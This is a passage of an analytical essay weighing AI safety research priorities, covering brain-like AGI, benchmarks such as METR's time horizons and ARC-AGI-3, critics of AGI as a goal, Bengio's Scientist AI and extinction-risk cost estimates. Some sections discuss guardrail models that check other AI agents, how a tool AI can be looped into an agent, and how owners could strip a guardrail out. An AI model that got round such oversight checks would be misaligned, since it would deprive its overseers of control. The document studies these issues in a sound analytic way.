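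A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that several newer architectures, such as Mamba and RWKV, match the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, but don't clearly beat it. The reader inferred that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. This is weak evidence against Byrnes, because these architectures also learn by predicting text, and he expects a different learning method. A better objection, also from a reader, is that developers could combine that method with LLMs and with imitation of text. The result would improve more gradually than Byrnes expects, and safety researchers would recognise parts of it.

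Alexander argues that the need for a new paradigm wouldn't buy much time in any case. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a years will probably last about another a years. In the form that reproduces his numbers, the chance that no replacement appears within t more years is

a / (a + t)

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 50% chance of a comparable advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three (the chance of none in three years is 9/12, or 75%). For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the rule gives a 25% chance within about five years.

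These results depend on how old a discovery one thinks AGI must replace. Alexander dates the multi-layer perceptron, an ancestor of all these networks, to 1967. If AGI must replace a discovery that old, the chance under the same rule reaches 25% only after about 20 years. Also, the rule estimates when an equally important advance will arrive, and that advance may not be the one that produces AGI. Still, a 25% chance within 20 years hardly justifies ignoring the problem.

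But Alexander's argument does not justify safety research on LLMs. If a new kind of system arrives in three years, safety methods that work only on LLMs will be useless then, and researchers will have little time to replace them.

### What the benchmarks can settle

Results from 2026 make it harder to argue that LLMs have stopped improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "50% time horizon", the time a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

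*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) reported a correction that cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Two months later, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours", so the test can't show how much further later models have gone. Horizons also don't measure reliability above 50%, since a model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the 16-hour tasks.

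ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The best AI system at launch scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). In July, the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that this model had scored 30.16%. In September, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view.

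Sceptics were not persuaded. The Next Web's headline was *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and the foundation itself said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026) reports that Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. The Strange Cosmos essay, written when GPT-5.4 was current, says that several reviews had debunked METR's graph and that people who cite it usually ignore its caveats.

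The objection about the harness is valid for comparisons between models, because only the 62.7% score is like for like. But that score is still more than a hundred times the best one from March. For safety purposes, the harness is part of the system, since a model acts on the world through the software around it. The extra 37 points came from better software, not a larger model. This fits Newport's claim that scale isn't enough, but it also shows that developers can add some of the missing pieces without abandoning LLMs.

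None of this proves that LLMs will become AGI. Byrnes set a much harder test, in which an AI must write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. That would take years, and METR's tasks become unreliable after 16 hours. Byrnes's scepticism is at least easier to check than a general denial that each new model is AGI, because he specified an achievement that would count against his view.

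### What would carry over to another design

If Byrnes or LeCun is right that AGI won't be an LLM, some safety research would still apply to it. Taylor and colleagues suggest a way to tell which research would. They consider a solution unsatisfactory if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover, or being unable to think of a particular strategy. They had more capable machine-learning systems in mind, but researchers can use the same procedure for a different design by listing what a method assumes and checking which assumptions would still be true.

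Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a useful case because it has already survived one change. People compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict which they will prefer, and training rewards the main system for outputs that the second network scores highly. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach simulated robots to move and software agents to play Atari games. Five years later developers were using it to turn LLMs into chatbots. Its main assumptions would fare differently in the kind of AGI that Byrnes expects:

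- People can tell a better output from a worse one. This depends on how hard the task is, so it would hold for easy tasks and fail for hard ones, just as it does for LLMs.
- Rewards can shape behaviour. This would probably hold, since Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games through trial and error.
- The system already knows a great deal about people. LLMs get this from text, which makes human feedback go further. A brain-like AGI would start with nothing, as the Atari players did, and RLHF had only to teach them simple games.
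- The system stops learning when training ends. This would fail, because a brain-like AGI would go on learning while people used it and could drift away from the behaviour that they had rewarded.

RLHF might therefore be a useful way to begin training a brain-like AGI, but developers couldn't rely on the result to last.

Tests before release would have the same problem. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning may fail to understand something during a test and work it out afterwards. Monitoring large data centres would help even less if training needed only a graphics card. Evidence of good behaviour in LLMs might not apply to such a system either. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* opens with the interviewer's surprise that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become so capable while remaining friendly. If an LLM is friendly because it imitates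 people, its friendliness is little evidence that a system that doesn't learn by imitation would be friendly too.

Descriptions of the safety problem seem to stay useful longer than solutions to it. Christiano's worry that developers can measure profit more easily than what people want applies to any system that learns from rewards. Some practical work should stay useful too. Byrnes himself wants researchers to develop protocols for testing dangerous systems in isolation before the new paradigm looks at all relevant.

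### Dividing a budget between two kinds of AGI

A researcher who isn't sure which kind of AGI will arrive can still work out how to divide effort between the kinds. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 safety researchers, with an 80% chance that AGI will develop out of LLMs and a 20% chance that it will be brain-like. Assume also that both kinds would be equally dangerous, and that each doubling of effort on either kind adds the same amount of safety.

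Let x be the number of researchers who work on LLMs. Let t be the transfer rate, the share of their work that would also help with brain-like AGI. The best division is the one that maximises

0.8 ln(x) + 0.2 ln(100 − x + t·x)

The solution is x = 80 / (1 − t), up to a maximum of 100. The last column of the table starts from Byrnes's estimate that about 95 in 100 people in the field assume AGI will come from LLMs.

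| Transfer rate t | Best division (LLMs / brain-like) | With 95 on LLMs and 5 on brain-like AGI, one more researcher does more good on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 / 20 | brain-like AGI, by a factor of 4.75 |
| 0.1 | 89 / 11 | brain-like AGI, by a factor of 1.4 |
| 0.16 | 95 / 5 | either, about equally |
| 0.5 | 100 / 0 | LLMs, by a factor of 2.7 |

Someone who is fairly confident that LLMs will lead to AGI should therefore still want more work on brain-like AGI if less than about 16% of LLM safety research would transfer to it. If each unit of safety were twice as valuable for brain-like AGI, as Byrnes might argue, the threshold would rise to about 30%. The transfer rate matters as much here as the probability that LLMs lead to AGI, but the dispute is almost entirely about the probability.

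The example also shows that two proposals in the Strange Cosmos essay are distinct. Uncertainty about AGI's design is a good reason to fund researchers who don't assume it will be an LLM, but not by itself a reason to cut total funding for safety research.

### Narrow software and biology

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks that even if researchers guess correctly about AGI, they will be working on the wrong danger. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he worries more about what he calls savants, programs that far exceed humans in only one or a few fields, such as predicting how proteins fold. A malicious person with such software and a laboratory might design a pandemic long before a superintelligence could.

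Sotos distinguishes an intelligence from the "peripheral systems" through which it affects the world, including weapons, laboratories and even words. Stalin was not a superintelligence, but he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, which killed a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos says the same brain could not have done this in Switzerland.

Sotos supports his priorities with a formula. If N people are each able to end civilisation, and each independently has a probability P of doing so in any year, the median number of years that civilisation survives is

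ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 molecular biologists and a one-in-a-million chance for each, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one biologist shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. The loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of biologists, so Sotos concludes that superintelligence would add little to the danger.

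That conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that a superintelligence is about as dangerous as one biologist. Sotos also considers a far more murderous machine, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, and equates it with 50,000 more biologists. He finds this reassuring because he thinks that many capable people are likelier to exist than software with the goal of killing everyone. But by his own formula, adding this machine to 3,000 biologists cuts the median from 231 years to about 13. Even with 30,000 biologists, it cuts the median from 23 years to less than nine.

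The formula also implies that superintelligence matters more as other dangers shrink. If governments followed Sotos's advice and cut the number of people able to cause a pandemic from 30,000 to 3,000, the loss from one extra dangerous entity would rise about a hundredfold, from seven hours to 28 days.

Sotos argues that savant software for biology must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel at biology too. But a general system could become good at biology at the same time as everything else, as Byrnes expects. Today's LLMs fit neither of Sotos's categories. They are useful in too many fields to be savants, and they don't greatly exceed humans in virtually all fields, as a superintelligence would.

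His practical advice is better than his case for ignoring superintelligence. Defences around dangerous equipment don't depend on how an AI system works, and they could slow down even a superintelligence. If its plan required seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox, making them would take time, which people could use to stop it. *Set Sail For Fail?* similarly suggests that making society more resilient may be easier than alignment. A company that checks every order for synthetic DNA obstructs a terrorist, an LLM and a brain-like AGI alike, so in the budget example this kind of work would have a transfer rate close to 1. Such defences would do much less against a machine that works by persuading people, because nobody can restrict access to words the way they can restrict access to smallpox.

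## The case that AGI is the wrong goal for research

Some critics object to AGI as a goal, no matter what design might lead to it. They think the companies trying to build it and the people trying to make it safe are making the same mistake, and that researchers should instead build systems with a stated purpose.

### Testing a machine that is meant to do everything

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the best-known version of this case in the journal First Monday in 2024. Their practical argument starts from ordinary engineering, in which a bridge designer states the load and weather the bridge must withstand, then tests it against both. They argue that nobody can write such a specification for a system meant to do any task, so nobody can work out which tests it should pass. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop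 safety protocols.

Critics who think AGI is the wrong goal favour narrower systems, such as software that looks for tumours in mammograms. Testers can collect images with known diagnoses, count the tumours the software misses and say which scanners and patients it suits. A hospital chatbot is harder to test because a good score on medical questions reveals little about the legal advice it might give a patient. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the article, Jaiswal (2025) adds that general models need such large datasets that their builders are less likely to document or understand the data.

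One reply is that evaluators already test general systems for specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking. These tests can reveal a danger but can't rule out others, and the attack on Hugging Face began during such a test. A better reply is that computers have no defined scope either, and engineers handle this by certifying them for particular uses. A hospital could approve an LLM only for summarising records. This works fairly well if the model can only read records and write summaries, but much less well if it can also run code and reach the internet.

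A defined task also doesn't make a system harmless. Facial recognition has one of the clearest tasks in AI, and it led to the wrongful arrests that critics of AI often cite. Sotos's "savants", which might help someone design a pandemic, would also be narrow systems. A narrow scope makes it possible to test a system properly, but someone still has to run the tests and act on the results.

In the other half of the article, Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI through transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings radically, to the eugenics of the twentieth century. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says that the people who want to accelerate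 AI and those who fear it imagine much the same utopia and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone.

Even if this history is entirely right, it has no bearing on whether anyone can test AGI, and a goal with disreputable origins can still be sound. The argument about testing is stronger and doesn't depend on the history.

### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, ask how a research field should choose its goals at all. They name six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

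- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word and assume that they want the same thing. OpenAI's public definition of AGI is about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but its agreement with Microsoft reportedly required systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.
- **Supercharging bad science.** Vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can refute. One research team took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".
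- **Presuming value-neutrality.** Researchers treat intelligence as a purely technical quantity, although deciding which abilities count is partly a moral and political choice.
- **Goal lottery.** Luck or money selects a goal that has little merit. Researchers chase the top score on a benchmark because it brings them funding and reputation, even when the score is a poor guide to how a system performs in use.
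- **Generality debt.** Developers promise that a system will be flexible and put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight different meanings of "generality" in machine learning.
- **Normalized exclusion.** The few companies that can afford enough computing power set the goals, without the people affected or experts from other fields.

Some critics of AGI as a research goal want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more people help choose them. They also suggest dividing computing power more evenly among approaches.

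Most of these traps are older than the enthusiasm for AGI, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept. They give examples of the pursuit of AGI making the traps worse but don't measure how much worse, and researchers would probably chase benchmark scores even without AGI as a goal. Their best historical example is deep learning, which the field neglected for decades while industry invested in expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules. This is a good argument for pursuing several approaches at once. However, it also supports the case for generality, because deep learning went on to beat many specialised systems that experts had designed by hand.

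One alternative is to keep AGI as the goal but define it better. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed levels of AGI modelled on the levels of driving automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such efforts might avoid some traps, but argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one grand vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals.

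In a footnote, they allow that strong agreement on one goal may be crucial in some circumstances, such as the climate crisis. People who fear AGI think they face a similar emergency. Someone could consistently accept all six traps, refuse to help build AGI and still want a large shared effort to prevent others from building it badly. The traps are therefore a better argument against pursuing AGI than against preparing for it.

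Many researchers appear to share at least part of this view. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* reports that 77% of experts polled by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly. But that option would appeal to almost anyone, including people who fear extinction from AI, so the result is weak evidence that researchers favor narrow systems.

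### Governing the technology that exists

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, applies the objection to policy in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Its subtitle calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". He rejects three assumptions behind the fear of AGI: that a machine's intelligence can be general and unlimited, that the machine will have desires and a will to survive, and that superior calculation would give it power over physical resources and institutions. He would rather regulate particular uses of AI.

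People who fear AGI don't need to assume it would have a will to survive, since the paper-clip machine would resist being switched off even without one. Mueller's point about power, which resembles Sotos's, is stronger, because regulators can watch the equipment, money and human help that a machine would need.

Eryk Salvaggio, who worked on the six traps paper, shares O'Sullivan's view that talk of AGI protects companies. He complains in Tech Policy Press that policy people discuss laws to stop AGI from controlling society, which lets them avoid discussing how AI companies might control society. In his view, treating these discussions as apolitical often means choosing to leave out corporate power.

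The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach similar conclusions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In slides of the same name, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. An LLM is an invention, a code editor built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens as people adopt the editor and change how they work. He says tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. On this account, research aimed at better models neglects most of the work that determines what AI does for people.

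Narayanan and Kapoor also think that preparing for superintelligence can make other dangers worse, because it would require central control over AI. They worry more about people using AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare or exploitation, and want to stop power from becoming concentrated. They favour resilience, which means strengthening society's defences against many kinds of attack. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. If someone steals a restricted model, the restriction has failed, but patched software and checks on DNA orders still work.

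*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology isn't normal just because its effects arrive gradually. The break-in at Hugging Face is a more concrete problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because it happened before any customer had adopted the agents. Slow diffusion gives people time to adjust to AI at work but offers little protection against laboratory accidents.

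Their argument also gives companies less protection from regulation than it might seem to. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that the argument doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, job displacement or environmental damage.

### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, does fear AGI, but he too thinks the companies are building the wrong thing. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object to agents, systems that act in the world to achieve goals. They argue that humans can dangerously lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals and ways of acting, so removing any one of these would prevent most such accidents. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and could only estimate probabilities.

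It would have two parts. A world model takes observations and generates theories about what causes what. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true. The world model prefers theories that fit the data and are short. In the standard form of this idea, a theory T that takes L bits to write down has a probability, given the data D, proportional to

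P(D | T) × 2^(−L)

The inference machine doesn't pick the best theory. To find the probability of an answer Y to a question X, it averages over all of them:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

This could make a system safer. Suppose a laboratory robot proposes heating a mixture, and two theories explain all earlier experiments equally well. One takes 100 bits to describe and predicts that nothing will happen. The other takes 103 bits and predicts an explosion. The shorter theory is 2³ = 8 times as probable, so the chance of an explosion is one in nine, or about 11%. An ordinary neural network might settle on the shorter theory and predict no danger. A Scientist AI set to block any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm would stop the robot.

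A Scientist AI would also treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would estimate separately whether it was true. An LLM, by contrast, learns to continue text as a person might, even one who is lying or mistaken.

Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the system to generate hypotheses and design experiments. They would also use it as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems, and eventually to study whether anyone can build superintelligence safely. In the short term they would adapt an existing LLM as a guardrail, because others might build dangerous agents before the full system, trained from scratch, is ready.

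Nobody has shown that the full version works at scale. Its probabilities are guaranteed to become correct only as computing power grows without limit, and researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on small theories in particular domains. Predictions can also change outcomes, as an election forecast might, so Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world that the AI doesn't affect. That removes one way of manipulating people but makes the forecast less useful to somebody who has to act in the real world.

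An older doubt is whether an AI built as a tool would remain one. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe how a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. The user asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. A short program can run this loop without the user. Something similar happened to LLMs in March 2023. About two weeks after GPT-4 appeared, a programmer released Auto-GPT, which repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to choose and carry out its next step.

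They propose that a second copy of the Scientist AI block questions and answers that are too likely to cause harm. This might stop an ordinary customer, but someone who steals or owns the system could remove the check. They also accept that technical measures alone can't solve this.

Even honest owners would have reasons to convert a Scientist AI into an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent researcher Gwern Branwen argued that agents would beat tools economically, because a tool has to wait for a human to decide, and that agents would also learn better, because they can choose which data to gather. Bengio and colleagues explain the current race similarly, with companies and countries competing by making AI more autonomous. A Scientist AI wouldn't remove that pressure, but Bengio and colleagues hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if people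 can get many of AI's benefits safely.

The guardrail is the most realistic use, since it doesn't require companies to give up agents. But it must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so its developers would have to keep up with the richest laboratories.

### What they would study instead

These critics agree that AGI is a bad target, but they would spend the effort on quite different things.

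| Who | Research they want more of | View of the danger from AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Torres | Systems for defined tasks, with safety protocols | Talk of it helps companies evade accountability |
| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | Many specific goals, chosen with affected people and other disciplines | They take no single position |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Useful applications, resilience and evidence that reduces uncertainty | Misuse by people worries them more |
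| Bengio and colleagues | AI that explains and predicts without acting | It could kill everyone |

How much the pursuit of AGI takes from this work again depends on the resource. Bengio and colleagues note that private investors now provide the vast majority of money for AI research, and cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion. Most investors attracted by that figure would not have paid for a tumour detector or a translation tool for a small language, so the displacement rate for their money is probably low. The rate is probably higher for computing power and skilled engineers, because both are scarce and the AGI companies can outbid a hospital or university for them.

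### The cost of waiting

Supporters of an innovation-first approach have the opposite complaint, that fear stops people from building enough. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In September 2026, as Amodei and other executives urged caution, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

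The moral argument against delaying AI is serious. If a delay postpones a cure by a year, the people who die that year for lack of it are victims of the delay, even though nobody can name them. Lost economic growth also accumulates. An economy that grows by 3% a year instead of 2% is about 10% larger after a decade, and the extra output can pay for a great deal of medicine and science.

A rough calculation suggests that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh the deaths caused by delaying advanced AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, a pause that delayed this by a year would lead to 600,000 more deaths. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the pause would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.0075 percentage points. If AI would prevent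 half of all deaths, the threshold rises to nearly 0.4 percentage points.

Both thresholds are low, even without counting future generations, so the innovation-first case is weak if pauses reduce the risk by even half a percentage point. The case is strong if pauses don't reduce the risk at all, which could happen if, for example, a less careful country carried on. Vance and Trump's argument therefore depends more on the claim that pauses don't work than on the claim about cures.

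The innovation-first case is much stronger against broad restrictions on AI than against restrictions on AGI alone. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't have stopped AlphaFold2, so a supporter of bounded systems could back the ban and still expect many of the cures. To oppose such a ban, innovation-first advocates need to show either that the most valuable cures depend on very general systems or that rules aimed at AGI would slow other AI work too.

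### Did fear of AGI help start the race?

Gebru says in Truthdig that, more than ten years earlier, someone told her about a speech at an effective altruism conference in which the investor Peter Thiel said that saving the world meant working on AI. She says people with such views were then on the fringe of the field but have since funded huge companies such as Anthropic. If she is right, fear of AGI both drew attention away from bounded systems and helped create their strongest competitors.

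The founding statements support her argument to different degrees. DeepMind, founded in 2010, said it aimed to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, which expresses hope and no fear. But its co-founder Shane Legg said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". The founders also met Thiel, their first major investor, through people worried about AI, according to the New York Times' *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023).

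In its December 2015 launch announcement, OpenAI mentioned both the benefits of human-level AI and the damage it could do if built or used incorrectly. OpenAI argued that a leading research institution should put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Sam Altman had been blunter in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which later became public in a lawsuit. He thought humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

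Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. In their launch statement of May 2021, they called large general systems useful but "unpredictable, unreliable, and opaque", and promised to work on those faults. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had funded research on existential risk for years, led the first investment round. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist and later convicted of fraud, led a $580 million round in 2022.

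So concern about safety was a real motive for OpenAI and Anthropic, and at least one of several for DeepMind. But to start an AGI company, the founders also had to believe that somebody would build AGI anyway and that they themselves would do it more responsibly. People who share the concern but reject those beliefs campaign for bans instead.

The effect is harder to establish than the motive, because it depends on what would have happened without these companies. Altman himself wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI co-founder who warns that AGI will kill everyone, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, but he was in a good position to know about OpenAI. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 alarmed Google's managers and pushed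 other companies to release rival products sooner.

On the other hand, Google would have had plenty of reasons to build powerful AI even if nobody had feared it. Andrew Ng, who dismissed that fear, helped start the Google Brain laboratory in 2011, and Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the promise of transformative effects as central to how companies sell AGI to investors, and that promise would attract money no matter who made it. Fear of AGI probably made the race start earlier and determined which companies would lead it, but some kind of race would very likely have started anyway.

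This record is also a poor guide to what another safety grant would do now. In 2010 few investors took AGI seriously, so a handful of worried people could greatly affect whether a company got started. In 2026 another grant to study how AI systems fail is unlikely to create a new competitor, though investing in a "responsible" AGI company might have the effect Gebru describes.

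## The case for putting extinction-level risk first

Many people who put extinction risk first agree that deployed AI already does serious damage. They rank extinction risk higher because extinction would destroy far more, nobody could undo it, and few people work on preventing it.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, judges a risk by how many people it would affect, how badly and with what probability. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors' descendants might live on Earth for another billion years. Most people see the difference between peace and the first war as bigger.

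If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, about 10^16 people will live here. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives. Bostrom concludes that people who want to help humanity as a whole should usually maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He calls this a rule of thumb at best, since there are other moral aims.

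Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, developed the argument in *The Precipice* (2020). Societies usually make a technology safer by trial and error, but that can't work for extinction because nobody would survive to learn from it. Ord put the existential risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that he got the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AGI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it would lead to existential catastrophe.

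The last part of the argument concerns neglectedness, or how little effort a problem receives relative to its size. Early work on a neglected problem usually does more good, because the easiest useful tasks have not yet been done. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the US could spend up to $10 billion over a decade on AI safety and governance. The government programme they mention as a promising step, a set of National Science Foundation grants announced in 2023, was worth $20 million.

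Yampolskiy and others add that a safe superintelligence would help with other problems too. In November 2026, Common Dreams reported that AI's supporters hope for cures, an answer to climate change and an end to scarcity. These are good reasons to want a safe superintelligence, but they support safety research only if the research makes a good outcome more likely. They also apply least to harms that don't come from a shortage of intelligence. Police forces, for example, already know how to stop arresting people based on a facial recognition match. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and fears the people who control the technology. A machine that obeyed its owners perfectly could help them with surveillance as well as medicine.

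### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, but they don't want governments to act on numbers like Bostrom's. A government that based its policy on the loss of 10^16 lives should accept almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation, and voters wouldn't accept that. Shulman and Thornley argue that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify spending far more on prevention than governments do now.

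A simple example shows what that argument needs. Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion. Let p be the probability that AI would otherwise kill all eight billion people now alive, and let f be the fraction of that risk that the programme removes. The average cost of saving one life is

$10 billion / (8 billion × p × f) = $1.25 / (p × f)

If p is 1% and the programme removes 1% of the risk, it saves 800,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. The table gives the cost per life for other values.

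| Probability of catastrophe (p) | Research removes 1% of the risk | Removes 0.1% | Removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 1% | $12,500 | $125,000 | $1.25 million |
| 0.1% | $125,000 | $1.25 million | $12.5 million |
| One in a million | $125 million | $1.25 billion | $12.5 billion |

American agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, and most of the estimates in the table are below that. But the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that bed nets against malaria save a life for about $5,000, and only the top left cell is lower. Research on extinction saves lives for less money than bed nets only if p × f is more than 0.025%.

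So if only people alive today count, there is a strong case for spending public money on extinction risk, but a much weaker one for ranking it above everything else. The table also can't show that spending on extinction risk does more good than work on the present harms of AI, because that comparison would require a similar estimate of what $10 billion would achieve against, say, fraud or wrongful arrests.

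Shulman and Thornley apply a stricter version of the government's test. They count only American lives, value each at $7 million, assume that a catastrophe would kill five in nine people and discount benefits by 7% a year. A $400 billion package against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters still passes if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. However, at most $10 billion of the package is for AI, so the overall result doesn't show that the AI spending is worthwhile. By the same method, that spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000.

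### How much would be too much?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year.

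In his model, people choose between consuming their income and spending some of it on safety. The best share to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the probability of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, about 180 for an average American. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a 1% risk and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of their income on safety.

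Jones then assumes that spending becomes less effective as it rises. In his central case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year of national output would remove a quarter. The best budget is then 15.8% of output every year for a decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%.

But with the other central assumptions unchanged, his equation gives a best budget of zero when the risk is below about 0.24%, because even the first dollar then buys too little safety. The best budget is also zero at a 1% risk if spending a full year of output would remove only a tenth of the removable part of the risk.

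Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the best budget averaged slightly more than 8% of output but was zero in about a third of the runs. Jones drew the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, and the effectiveness from almost the whole possible range. The average therefore depends on the ranges he chose, and he had no measurements on which to base the range for effectiveness.

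Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate that people would give up at least 70% of their yearly consumption to reduce a 10% risk of extinction to zero. The estimate applies only to removing the risk entirely, and no one is offering a way to do that.

### Errors in the astronomical numbers

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that additional good lives make the world better, but still finds that figures like Bostrom's are much too high.

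Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a reduction in the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, so the reduction would require making the world roughly 100,000 times safer, mostly in centuries that nobody alive can control.

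Bostrom's calculation also leaves out other dangers. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to last only about four more centuries (0.8 / 0.2), and Bostrom's 10^16 future lives become four billion. Oddly, the more dangerous someone thinks the world will remain, the less good they should expect from removing any single danger.

Thorstad's other correction is to Bostrom's assumption that at least a billion people will always be alive. Fertility has fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, and Thorstad cites a projection that if the global rate settles at 1.66 births per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

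Defenders of the astronomical argument reply that the risk may not stay high. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity gets through the next few centuries and is almost perfectly safe afterwards. The expected number of future lives, using Bostrom's population figures, is still about 10^14. The arithmetic is right, but almost all the value now depends on that 1% chance, which nobody knows how to estimate.

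Thorstad's corrections hardly affect the case based only on people alive today. At a background risk of 20% per century, someone with 40 years left to live would lose only about 4% of those years on average.

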